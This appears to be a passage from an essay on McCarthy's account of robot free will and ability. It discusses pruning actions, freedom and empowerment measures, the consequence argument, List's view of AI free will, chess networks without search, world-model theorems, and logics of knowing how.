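A robot can't work out the consequences of everything its motors allow. It first discards actions with obviously bad consequences, as people do in McCarthy's account, and then compares only the rest. "I can, but I won't" describes an action the robot rejected after comparing it with others, such as going back to the charger. "I could, but I really can't" describes an action it discarded before the comparison, such as driving down the stairs.

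Pruning is risky because the robot discards an action after only a rough look at it. Driving down the stairs is usually a terrible idea, but in a fire it might be the robot's best chance. A robot that had stored "I can't go down the stairs" as a fact would have no reason to reconsider. It would do better to store the action as possible but excluded, along with the reason, so that it could reconsider the action if the alternatives got bad enough.

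McCarthy also wanted a robot to think about its list of possible actions as a whole. Chess players call a position cramped when it has few moves that are not disastrous, and they try to cramp an opponent even if they have no other reason to think the opponent's position is bad. An ordinary chess program of the time scored its moves one by one, without evaluating them as a set. A more capable robot might notice that it has too few possibilities in some kind of situation and make sure it has more next time. People do this when they drive to work instead of cycling so that they can shop on the way home if they want to.

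To express this, McCarthy defines an ordering of situations by freedom. It uses fluents, which are facts or quantities that can change from one situation to the next, such as where the robot is. Situation s1 is at least as free as s2 if every fluent the person could bring about from s2 with a single action can also be brought about from s1:

```
s1 ≥freedom s2  if and only if, for every fluent f:
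    if some action in s2 leads to a situation where f holds,
    then some action in s1 leads to a situation where f holds
```

A robot could then choose the action that leads to the freer situation, just as John chooses the one that leads to more money. But the definition is so demanding that it rarely ranks two situations. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of nine squares, closed at both ends, and can step left, step right or stay where it is. In one action it can reach square 4, 5 or 6 from square 5, but only square 1 or 2 from square 1. Most people would say the robot has more freedom in the middle, but by McCarthy's definition neither square is at least as free as the other, since the robot can't get from square 5 to square 1 in one action.

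In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which avoids this difficulty by counting outcomes. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later sensor readings. If nothing is left to chance, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. If the robot can sense which square it is on, its empowerment over one step is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in the middle of the corridor and log₂ 2, or 1 bit, at either end. If it is boxed in and can't move, its empowerment is 0. Slippery wheels also lower empowerment, because different commands no longer lead reliably to different squares.

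Neither measure depends on whether the results are good. If the charger is on square 1 and the battery is nearly flat, the robot should go there even though the middle of the corridor scores higher. Looking further ahead solves this problem, since a robot with a dead battery can't bring about anything new, but it doesn't help with an agent that has good reason to want fewer choices.

McCarthy notes that people sometimes want fewer choices. They burn their bridges, nail their flag to the mast so that they can't lower it in surrender, or promise someone lifelong love. He suggests two reasons but says that the conditions are too difficult for him to formalize. People may fear that they will want something different later, or the commitment may benefit them now. The second reason could easily apply to a robot, whose owner might let it into the garden only if it first gives up the ability to open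 the gate. It is less clear whether the first reason applies. In his 1984 letter, McCarthy thought that a robot, unlike a person, should be able to change its wishes at will so that its higher-level goal always takes priority. Such a robot would have less need to limit its own choices, as long as that goal stayed the same.

### Only one branch was ever possible

Someone could accept all these formulas and still deny that John has a choice. On this view, the branch that leads to S2 is an entry in a calculation, and it was never a way the world could go. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for this conclusion, the consequence argument, in a 1975 paper and again in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). In his example, a judge has only to raise his hand at a certain moment to prevent an execution, and he leaves it down. Nobody is holding his arm and he has thought the matter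 over calmly. If determinism is true, van Inwagen argues, he could not have raised it:

1. The state of the world before the judge was born, together with the laws of nature, logically implies that he leaves his hand down.
2. If he had raised it, then either that past state or the laws would have been different from what they were.
3. So if he could have raised it, he could have made some part of this combination of past and laws false.
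4. But he could do nothing about the state of the world before he was born, and he could do nothing about the laws.
5. Therefore he could not have raised his hand.

Van Inwagen's argument differs from the fatalism that Hobart found in Eddington's worry about smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, philosophers generally agree that fatalists make a mistake, because a statement about tomorrow can be true without being necessary. Van Inwagen doesn't make that mistake, and his argument allows the judge's thinking to affect what he does. Moore's suggestion that the judge would have raised his hand if he had chosen to doesn't answer the argument, because the same five steps show that he could not have chosen to.

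The argument applies equally to the robot. Its code, map and battery reading were in place before it started comparing options, and together they imply that it will finish the hallway. The robot could do nothing about any of them. An incompatibilist can therefore accept McCarthy's theory as an accurate account of how the machine selects its next movement, while denying that the machine has real alternatives.

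McCarthy answers this kind of objection without discussing van Inwagen's premises. He says that if we look closely at how a brain or a chess program deterministically makes decisions, we have to reintroduce free will, "or imitation free will if your philosophy forbids calling it real free will". In 2000 he gave a further reason for the robot to treat its alternatives as open. While deciding by reasoning, a program has not yet computed what it will do, so it is appropriate for it to consider itself able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

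The point about not having computed the answer would be weak on its own, because a man in a locked room may not know that the door is locked and still can't leave. But McCarthy's "can" also requires that some sequence of outputs would bring about the result. No movement of the man's arms and legs would get him through the locked door, but some series of wheel movements would get the robot to its charger. By the consequence argument, the man and the robot are in the same position, because the past and the laws of nature rule out both the man's leaving and the robot's turning back. A robot that used "can" in van Inwagen's sense would lose the distinction between a blocked route and one it won't take, and it needs that distinction to plan.

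In a Stanford news story, McClure (2011) reported a similar view from the philosopher John Perry, who distinguishes "won't" from "can't". Perry complains that philosophers defined "can" in terms of "possible", even though people and animals had a working idea of what they could do long before there was language.

An incompatibilist can reply that a useful way of speaking isn't necessarily a true one, so it matters which of the five steps a compatibilist rejects. David Lewis, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), rejects the argument because "could have made the laws false" has two meanings. It can mean that the judge was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken. It can also mean that he was able to do something that would itself be or cause a violation. Lewis thinks the judge had only the first ability. The second is incredible, but van Inwagen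 needs it to get from step 3 to step 5.

McCarthy and Hayes's example of cutting the wires makes Lewis's point easier to see. When we ask what would happen if the robot turned back, we keep its past the same and disconnect its computer from its wheels. The house is then no longer working normally, but the robot didn't cause the failure. So "the robot can turn back" doesn't imply that it has power over its own program or over physics. But the claim is about the house with the wires cut, so it won't satisfy an incompatibilist who is asking about the house as it is.

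### Alternatives at the level of agents

Many compatibilists weaken or drop the requirement for alternatives, but the philosopher Christian List keeps it. He thinks there can be a real fork in the road even if physics is deterministic, because a system may be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. In remarks that Why Evolution Is True's *More about Christian List’s confusing views of free will* (2019) quotes and attacks, he considers someone who was always going to choose coffee but would have chosen tea if the world had been a little different. List doesn't find this kind of alternative attractive, because he wants the fork to be real.

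A toy robot with four physical states shows how a deterministic robot can have alternatives. State 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 always leads to state 4, so the physics is deterministic. When we describe the robot as an agent, states 1 and 2 both count as "deciding whether to recharge", because they differ only in some detail of its circuits. State 3 counts as "cleaning" and state 4 as "heading for the charger". In this description, deciding can lead to either cleaning or heading for the charger, even though states 1 and 2 can each lead to only one physical state.

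List compares this with the weather, which may be indeterministic at the level of weather even if every air molecule follows deterministic laws. The post on Why Evolution Is True rejects the analogy. That is understandable, because the robot is always in either state 1 or state 2, and only one thing can happen next in each. The robot seems to have alternatives only because we have left out which state it is in.

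In 2000, McCarthy took a position closer to the critic's. He imagined superhuman Martians who can calculate a chess program's next move from its electronics. A human player looking at the board may only be able to rule out the disastrous moves, leaving two that the program might make. McCarthy calls the player's picture a nondeterministic approximation to the program. List holds that a higher-level description is more than an approximation if our best explanations depend on it. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), he points out that no software engineer could do without the software level of description, even though a computer is also a physical system in which electricity flows through microchips.

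Whether this answers van Inwagen depends on what "could" describes. The robot in its exact physical state had one possible continuation, but the robot considered as an agent with certain beliefs and aims may have had two. Hobart made a related point when he said that "could" describes the person and not a passing phase of him. List has a better reason for this view, because he can point to explanations in psychology and economics that describe people as agents without mentioning their molecules.

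Greedy John is still a problem for List's view. The description of John as an agent includes his beliefs and preferences, which are enough to determine that he does A1. No hidden physical detail could have made him act differently. So if alternatives require indeterminism at the level of agents, John has none, even though he chooses exactly as McCarthy's theory prescribes.

List's 2024 paper contains an argument that avoids this problem. He says that to explain an action by the agent's beliefs and desires, we have to assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them and chose one on that basis. An economist who explains why a shopper bought tea assumes that the shopper could have bought something else. John's case fits this pattern, since Result gives him his options, Prefers evaluates them and Choose picks one. So the explanation of why he does A1 presupposes that A2 was an option,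 however predictable his greed makes him. But an incompatibilist can reply that this only shows what we assume when we explain actions in this way, and that the assumption may be false.

### Which machines qualify

List applies the same reasoning to AI systems. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions: it acts on intentional states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and those states make the difference to what it does. The vacuuming robot would meet the third condition if it would have gone to the charger had it valued a full battery differently. List tests for all three by asking whether we can understand and predict the system's behaviour without describing it in these terms. If we can't, the system has free will in what he calls a pragmatic sense. He does not require its algorithms to be indeterministic, so the randomness with which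 chatbots usually pick their words would not give them free will.

List takes seriously the objection that language models are only "stochastic parrots", a phrase from Emily Bender and colleagues for systems that produce likely-looking text. A model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which suggests that no stable belief lies behind any of them. List replies with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that training rewards a model for predicting text well, and an accurate internal map of the world might help it do that. A model could therefore end up with states that work like beliefs even though nobody designed it to have them. Whether any particular model has such states is largely an empirical question, and List thinks the same is true of stable goals.

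List's test may exclude simple machines. Anyone with the vacuuming robot's code can read off the two scores and see why it finished the hallway, so perhaps nobody needs to describe it as an agent. For a large neural network that no one can read in this way, the best available explanation may refer to beliefs and goals. If researchers later explained the network well without referring to them, it would seem to lose its free will, although nothing in it had changed. List could say that an explanation is indispensable only if no better one exists, whether or not anyone has found it, but then it will often be hard to know which machines pass.

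McCarthy claimed less for this kind of description. In 2006 he wrote that attributing beliefs or free will to a machine is most straightforward when we know how the machine works and most useful when we don't, and that it is perhaps never logically required, even for people. His own test for free will depends on what happens inside the system. By that test, a frog that sees two flies and snaps at one has free will only if it considers the consequences of catching each, and McCarthy suspected that it doesn't. List allows the evaluation of options to be fast and "instinctive", so the frog might pass List's test and fail McCarthy's, as might a chess program that looks up its moves in a table.

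## Whether a competent robot must represent its alternatives

A machine can play a game perfectly without considering alternatives. McCarthy concedes this in his 2005 paper, although it seems to undercut his claim that a robot has to apply "can" to itself. The usual tic-tac-toe program compares its possible moves. But each of the nine squares is either empty or marked with an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and a programmer could store the right move for each. The program would then only have to look up the current board. It would make the same moves as before, but by McCarthy's definition it would no longer have free will. He adds that the computer scientist Ken Thompson had already built chess programs that work this way for endings with five or fewer pieces.

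McCarthy kept his claim but limited it to larger problems. No table can cover all of chess, so he conjectured that every successful chess program must compare consequences. Robots, he wrote, will have to reason about their choices "once they get beyond what can be achieved with situation-action rules". The vacuuming robot may already have reached that point. If its hallway has 100 squares, each clean or dirty, the floor alone has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰.

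Thompson built the table by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from finished games to find the best move in each earlier position. So a program compared the moves before the game started, and the program that plays doesn't repeat the work. The designers of a simple robot could likewise do all its comparing in advance.

### Why list actions the robot won't take?

Anna Salamon, who writes about rationality and AI, posed this as a puzzle in 2009. She defined a could/would/should algorithm as one that chooses like this:

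1. It has a list of alternatives a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, labelled as actions it "could" take.
2. For each alternative aᵢ, it estimates a payoff U(aᵢ), labelled as what it "would" get by taking that alternative.
3. It takes the alternative with the highest payoff, which is the one it "should" take.

The vacuuming robot uses an algorithm of this kind, and so do people at least some of the time. Salamon asked why a deterministic machine that runs one should do any better than a deterministic machine built another way. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without a list of options. A robot with a good enough lookup table would take the same option as the vacuuming robot, so we can't explain the vacuuming robot's advantage by saying that it gets the best of several options that are really open to it.

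Her definition also allows any list of actions and any payoffs. A robot that can't fly but lists "fly to the charger" with a payoff of 100 is still running a could/would/should algorithm, and it will stay in the hallway trying to fly. The algorithm is only useful if the robot can perform the actions on its list and the payoffs roughly match what would happen if it did.

Part of the answer to Salamon is probably that facts about the world take less space to store than decisions. Suppose a house has 20 rooms and 25 doors. A robot without a map needs an instruction for every pair of starting room and destination, or 20 × 19 = 380 instructions. A robot with a map stores the 25 doors and works out a route when it needs one. If someone locks a door, the robot with the map deletes one entry, while the other may have dozens of wrong instructions. The robot with the map can also run an errand nobody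 planned for, such as visiting the kitchen and the study in whichever order is shorter.

If a robot's tasks keep changing, this is a good reason to build it to compare options. But other methods might get the same result, and there are now some candidates in chess.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a program could play chess without searching through future moves. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to imitate Stockfish 16, which does search and was the strongest chess engine at the time. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move on about 530 million boards from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then tried three versions of the network. The scores below are for small networks with 9 million parameters.

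| Version | What the network predicts | How the program picks a move | Puzzles solved | Agrees with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | The chance of winning, given a board and one legal move | Scores every legal move and plays the highest | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| State-value | The chance of winning, given a board | Tries every legal move and plays the one that leaves the opponent worst off | 77.5% | 58.5% |
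| Imitation | The move Stockfish would choose, given a board | Plays the most probable move | 65.7% | 56.7% |

The state-value version is very close to McCarthy's theory of choice. The rules of chess supply the result of each move, and the network supplies the preference among the results. The action-value version also scores every legal move, but without computing the resulting position. It learned these preferences between actions from billions of examples. McCarthy had considered a version of his theory with such preferences, but he doubted it because he could not see how to represent them except as preferences between the resulting situations.

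Only the imitation version chooses a move without comparing outcomes. It scores each move by the probability that Stockfish would play it, but does not estimate what would happen afterwards.

The imitation version was the weakest, but most of the action-value version's advantage seems to have come from its larger dataset, so the result is weak evidence that a good player has to score its options. One board provides about thirty legal moves for the action-value version to learn from and only a single best move for the imitation version. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three versions on equal amounts of data, the results largely supported this explanation.

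Their largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Only 1.33% of the puzzle boards had appeared in its training data, so it could not have solved most of them from memory. But the program around the network still goes through a list of alternatives on every turn, so the network is not a counterexample to Salamon's or McCarthy's view.

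Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, is a better example. It has a policy network that assigns a probability to each move in a position, and the engine normally combines this network with a search. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's policy network on its own was rated 2292, about level with their best network at 2299. So a program can play strong chess without explicitly comparing outcomes, though look-ahead evidently helps a great deal. Adding search raised Leela's rating to 2858, and it raised the rating of AlphaZero, an earlier engine from DeepMind, from 1777 to 2470.

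A lack of look-ahead also caused a failure in the networks trained on Stockfish's estimates. When a network was winning easily, several moves could all score close to 100%, leaving it no reason to prefer, say, checkmate in three to checkmate in five. It had no memory of what it had been doing, so on the next turn it could switch to a different way of winning. Sometimes it kept switching until it drew or even lost a game it should have won. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem by having Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

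Later work has improved chess networks both with and without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a chess-specific design that beats ordinary transformers of similar size with less computation. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), a model trained on 54.3 billion chess move values also guides a search.

### Many goals require a model

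Unlike a chess program, which has one goal and fixed rules, a household robot gets different instructions every day. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that is good enough at many long tasks must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They were responding in part to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations.

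The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and has no randomness of its own. Each goal it receives is a sequence of sub-goals to complete in order, or a choice between two such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer. On every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

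The proof recovers the model by asking the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose our robot gets over a raised door sill on 70% of attempts, and we don't know this. We offer it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then get over the sill at most k times in ten attempts
- turn right first, then get over the sill more than k times in ten attempts

The turn has no effect on the crossings and only commits the robot to one of the bets. When k is 6, the chance of more than six crossings is about 65%, so a perfect robot turns right. When k is 7, the chance of more than seven is about 38%, and it turns left. We can tell from where it switches that it crosses about seven times in ten, without looking inside it. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a model of the whole environment.

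A robot that isn't perfect may choose the wrong bet when the two are almost equally good, which blurs the switching point. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees that

```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For the sill, with P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.22 of the true value if the robot can handle 11 sub-goals and within about 0.07 if it can handle 101. A robot that is good at longer tasks must have a more accurate model.

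The exception is an agent whose goals all have to be achieved by its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Suppose one button opens a door 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. The agent should press the first button, but it should do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%, because it only has to know which button is more likely to work.

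They also tested the method on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents violated the theorem's main assumption, since each failed completely at some goals. The agents' choices still yielded a fairly accurate model as long as they did well on average at long goals, and the average error shrank at the rate the theorem would suggest. This is encouraging for real robots, although an environment of 20 states is far simpler than a house.

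### A model without a list

The theorem recovers the probability of each next state given the current state and an action, which is a probabilistic version of the function McCarthy called Result. This covers most of the "would" part of Salamon's algorithm. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agent lists its options and compares them.

A robot could meet all the theorem's conditions by using a huge table that lists the right action for every possible goal and every possible history up to some length. An observer could extract an accurate model from the robot's choices, yet the robot would only ever look up one entry at a time, just like the tic-tac-toe program. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The paper is titled *General agents need world models* in the conference proceedings,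 but "contain", the verb in the title above, is more accurate.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that definitions of reasoning in terms of world models confuse the information a system has with the computation it performs. McCarthy's claim about "can" involves both, since the robot must know what its actions would lead to and must go through those actions. The theorem supports the first requirement for robots with many long tasks but does not settle the second.

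Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random. An agent whose failure rate is below one half must still learn its environment, even if it randomizes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that observe only their own history, so whatever they know about the world has to be in their memory. This at least places the model inside the agent, though the agent may not use it as a list of options.

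Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, raise a more serious doubt about whether any real agent meets the conditions. They consider deterministic agents that respond only to the current state and the goal, and prove that if such an agent is less than perfect, it will exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some long enough goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For the door sill, with the same failure rate and 101 sub-goals, their bound on the error is about 0.03 instead of 0.07. A robot might then have an excellent model of its doorways and a very poor one of the stairs. However, their procedure needs a transition's true probability as an input to certify it, so it can check an agent's knowledge only of transitions whose probabilities the tester already knows.

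### Six baffles and a forked tube

McCarthy thought experiments could show whether an animal has free will in his sense, and he designed one for apes. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off a shelf in that direction. The prize hits a baffle, which deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, so it could work out where each choice would send the prize.

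With a single baffle, the ape might simply learn which way to push for each setting. McCarthy therefore suggested six baffles in sequence, each with two settings, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The ape would train on 32 of them and then face the other 32. If it succeeded without further trial and error, he thought we could reasonably conclude that it could predict the bounces. An ape that guessed would get about 16 of the 32 right, and would get 24 or more right only about once in 286 tests.

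This would be good evidence that the ape hadn't memorized a table. But it might have found a shortcut, especially if one of the baffles usually decided where the prize went. The chess networks raise a bigger difficulty, because they do well on a far larger version of this test without explicitly following the game forward. Almost every puzzle board is new to them. An ape might likewise have learned to judge a row of baffles at a glance. So the test can distinguish memory from more general knowledge, but it can't show that the ape compared two outcomes.

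Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf ran a simpler test with apes and young children in 2016. They dropped a reward into a tube that forks into two exits, so that nobody could tell where it would come out. Four-year-olds generally put a hand under each exit, while apes and two-year-olds tended to cover only one. The apes may have been thinking of only one possible outcome, but they may also have been satisfied with catching about half the rewards, or found it awkward to use both hands. An animal that covers both exits might have learned to do so from earlier trials, so its behaviour on the first trial is especially informative. Even a clear success would not be quite what McCarthy was looking for, because the tube determines which exit the reward takes, and a child can prepare for two things that might happen without comparing two things it might do.

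### Looking inside

McCarthy defined free will by internal structure, so it makes sense to look there for evidence of it. He described what would change his mind about frogs. Suppose an area of a frog's brain responds to the taste of a fly in its mouth, and responds weakly when the frog merely sees a fly. If the frog saw two flies, and this area responded to each in turn before the frog consistently chose according to taste, McCarthy would accept that the frog was comparing consequences.

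Researchers have done something similar with a transformer version of Leela's policy network, which treats each square of the board much as a chatbot treats a word. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a simple program reading the network's internal activity could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activity on the square where that later move would end also had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose now, which suggests that the network uses this information as well as containing it. The network seems to have learned to look ahead without being programmed to.

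Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh ahead, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. More importantly for McCarthy's question, he found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. When he disrupted the squares involved in one of two promising lines, the network often switched to the other. He chose puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead, so the network may look ahead much less in ordinary positions.

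A robot may also look ahead and then ignore the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences for certain kinds of moves can override a network's look-ahead. A robot with the same flaw would represent its alternatives correctly but choose without using that information.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how another version of Leela evaluates particular moves, and finds that it processes different candidates largely in parallel. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, but gave 35.8% to a pawn capture and 26.1% to a different queen move. Lin and colleagues traced the mating move's low probability to circuits that gave too much weight to defence. A program that tried each legal move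 and checked for mate would have found the win immediately.

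## When a way exists but the robot does not know it

A robot that doesn't know a safe's combination gets little help from the fact that some series of turns opens it. McCarthy and Hayes take up this problem in the second half of their 1969 paper, where they describe actions by their results instead of using automata.

They begin with a safe that opens with a key. If someone has a key that fits and is standing at the safe, then using the key will leave the safe open. It is tempting to write the same rule for a combination safe, with "has the combination" in place of "has the key". But nobody needs to *have* anything to open a combination safe. Anyone who turns the dial in the right way opens it, whether they know what they are doing or not. Nor is it clear what it would mean to have the number 34125. So their rule does not mention knowledge at all:

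```
at(p, sf, s) ∧ csafe(sf)
    → open(sf, result(p, opens2(sf, combination(sf)), s))
```

In words, if person p is at a combination safe sf, then the safe will be open after p dials its combination. To bring knowledge back in, McCarthy and Hayes introduce the idea of a feasible strategy, one that the person has the knowledge and abilities to carry out. "Dial the combination" may not be feasible, because p may not know the combination. But p can always dial whatever p *thinks* the combination is, if p has any idea at all. They write this as idea-of-combination(p, sf, s), and p knows the combination if

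```
idea-of-combination(p, sf, s) = combination(sf)
```

With this equation as a premise, a program can prove that p is able to open the safe by a feasible strategy.

Feasibility now depends on how we describe a strategy. If the robot's idea of the combination is correct, "dial the combination" and "dial my idea of the combination" describe the same turns of the dial, but the strategy counts as feasible only under the second description. Logicians call this referential opacity, which means that swapping one name for another of the same thing can turn a true statement into a false one. The President's telephone number raised the same difficulty.

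McCarthy and Hayes admitted that their device was ad hoc. It needs one function for ideas of combinations, another for ideas of telephone numbers, and so on. A single function for ideas of anything would not work because their language always allows equals to replace equals. If John's number is 321-7580, someone's idea of John's number would have to be the same as their idea of 321-7580, so everyone who understood the number would count as knowing it was John's.

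Their equation also wrongly counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose the robot picks 34125 at random and happens to be right. The equation holds, so the robot counts as knowing the combination, although it has no reason to rely on the number.

### One plan for every case

A safe with a three-digit combination has 1,000 possible combinations. A robot that has only read the label on the safe knows that one of them works. We can write what it knows, and what it would need to know, with the symbol ∃, which means "there is":

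```
Know(∃c Opens(c))    the robot knows that some combination opens the safe
∃c Know(Opens(c))    there is a combination that the robot knows opens the safe
```

The two lines differ only in the order of "know" and "there is". The order matters because the robot knows something only if it is true in every possible world, meaning every way things might be as far as the robot knows. The ignorant robot has 1,000 possible worlds, one for each combination. Each world has a combination that opens the safe, so the first line is true. The second line is false because it requires a single combination that opens the safe in all 1,000 worlds, and each combination works in only one. A lucky guess doesn't make the second line true, because the guessed number fails in the other 999 worlds.

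McCarthy gave a chess example in 2000. Someone who reads in a newspaper chess column that White can checkmate in three moves knows that a way exists, but may not yet have worked it out.

The computer scientist Robert Moore, who is not the G. E. Moore of the conditional analysis, built a general theory on this distinction. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, complained that AI planning programs usually assumed complete knowledge of everything relevant. If an agent was physically able to perform an action that would achieve a goal, the programs concluded that the agent could achieve it. Moore's main thesis is that the knowledge an action requires is knowledge of *which* action to take. Someone who wants to call Smith may know perfectly well that he has to dial Smith's number, but not whether that means dialling 221-1111 or 221-1112. His proof about the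 safe relies on a rule that we can write like this:

```
∃x Know(A, x = Act ∧ Res(Do(A, Act), P))  →  Can(A, Act, P)
```

Here Act is a description, such as "dial the combination". Agent A can achieve P by doing Act if there is a particular action x that A knows to be the action described and knows will bring about P. If A knows that the combination is 345, then dialling 345 opens the safe in every world compatible with A's knowledge, so A can open it. If A only knows that the combination is the last three digits of Mary's telephone number, A also needs to know Mary's number.

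Moore also wanted a robot to be able to plan how to find out what it doesn't know. An agent with the combination written on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper first. Sometimes the robot must also infer something from what it sees. A robot that dips blue litmus paper into a solution sees only the paper's colour, but it can work out whether the solution is acidic if it knows that it has just done the test and how acid affects the colour. A visitor who finds a strip of red paper on the table, without knowing about the test, learns nothing about the solution. Moore's theory can derive which actions will work as tests from facts such as how acid affects litmus paper, so nobody has to list the tests in advance.

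### Looking before choosing

Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, extended this approach to plans with many steps. In their example, an agent knows that there is a treasure behind one of two doors and a monster behind the other, but not which is which. They define ability as follows:

```
Can(φ, s) = ∃σ Know(CanGet(φ, σ, now), s)
```

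σ is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. CanGet(φ, σ, now) means that if the agent follows σ from the present situation, it will know at every step which action comes next, and it will reach a situation where it knows that the goal φ has been achieved. An agent can achieve a goal if there is a single rule that it knows will get it there.

| Rule | Treasure behind door 1 | Treasure behind door 2 | Does the agent know what to do at each step? |
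|---|---|---|---|
| Go through door 1 | Treasure | Monster | Yes |
| Go through door 2 | Monster | Treasure | Yes |
| Go through the door that hides the treasure | Treasure | Treasure | No |
| Look through a window in door 1, then go through the door that hides the treasure | Treasure | Treasure | Yes |

Without the window, the agent has only the first three rules, and each fails in a different place. The window adds a fourth rule, which works. Looking is the same action wherever the treasure is, so the agent knows how to start. What it sees then rules out one of the two worlds. If it sees the treasure, it knows to go through door 1 next, and if it sees the monster, it knows to go through door 2. It can work all this out before it looks, so it is already able to get the treasure before it knows where the treasure is.

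Their harder example is an agent chopping down a tree. The agent knows that the tree will fall after some finite number of chops, but not how many. It should be able to fell the tree by chopping, looking, and chopping again until the tree is down, and by their definition it can. Lespérance and colleagues had also tried a simpler definition, on which an agent can do something only if it knows of some specific number of steps that will be enough. That definition fails here because the agent doesn't know of any specific number of chops that will be enough, even though it knows that such a number exists. So a robot needs a plan that it knows will work, but it doesn't need to know how many steps the plan will take.

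Their definition implies that the agent can't achieve the goal if it has no way to tell whether the tree is down, even if the tree does fall. This is sensible for a robot that must decide when to stop chopping, but it seems too strict as an account of ability in general. Suppose every letter eventually arrives, but there is no limit to how long one may take and the sender never hears back. Most people would say that the sender can get a letter to Australia by posting it, but the definition implies that he can't.

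Whether a plan is usable also depends on the agent carrying it out. "Look through the window, then pick a door so that you end up at the treasure" is enough for an agent that thinks ahead before it picks, but an agent that chooses arbitrarily whenever its instructions leave something open needs to be told which door goes with which sight. Lespérance and colleagues give an extreme example, an instruction that works for any achievable goal: until you know that the goal holds, do something. An ideally smart agent can follow this instruction if and only if it can achieve the goal, so they call planning for such an agent "absolutely trivial".

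Robots at the other extreme do almost no thinking while they act. In *What robots can do* (1998), Lin and Levesque consider a robot with basic actions, including sensing actions that give yes-or-no answers. They prove that a simple programming language is universal for such robots, meaning that if a goal is effectively achievable, some program in the language achieves it. According to Lespérance and colleagues, a program in this language can branch only on the result of the sensing action just performed, so the robot always knows how to carry out the next step. The result resembles the theorem that Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computers, can compute every recursive function. Even when a suitable program is known to exist, it still has to be found. Lespérance and colleagues thought the ideal would be a method for turning a proof that the agent can reach its goal into a program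 for reaching it.

### Having the information and finding the answer

McCarthy and Hayes had already noticed that existence, information and search come apart. They list three things we might mean when we say that a computer program can achieve some result:

1. There is a subprogram that would achieve the result if it were in memory and running, and there is room for it. The main program may have no idea that it exists.
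2. There is such a subprogram, and the information in memory implies that it would work, by a proof that the program is able to check.
3. The program's ordinary problem-solving procedure will find such a subprogram if it ever takes the result as a subgoal.

Suppose the combination of a safe is the two prime factors of a number printed on its door, smaller factor first. If the number is 8,051, a robot can try small primes in turn until it finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so it can open the safe in all three senses. Now suppose the number has 600 digits and its two prime factors have about 300 digits each. The robot still has all the information it needs, and it could quickly check the factors if someone showed them to it. But its ordinary problem-solving would not find them in any reasonable time, so it can open the safe in the sense of having a checkable solution but not in the sense of finding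 one.

The logics of knowing how don't capture this difference. To keep his theory simple, Moore assumes that agents draw every valid conclusion from what they know, though he was aware that people don't. The factors follow logically from the number on the door, so his ideal agent knows them as soon as it reads the number. The theory is good at identifying missing information, such as what is written on an unread piece of paper, but it can't represent an agent that has the information and gets stuck on the arithmetic.

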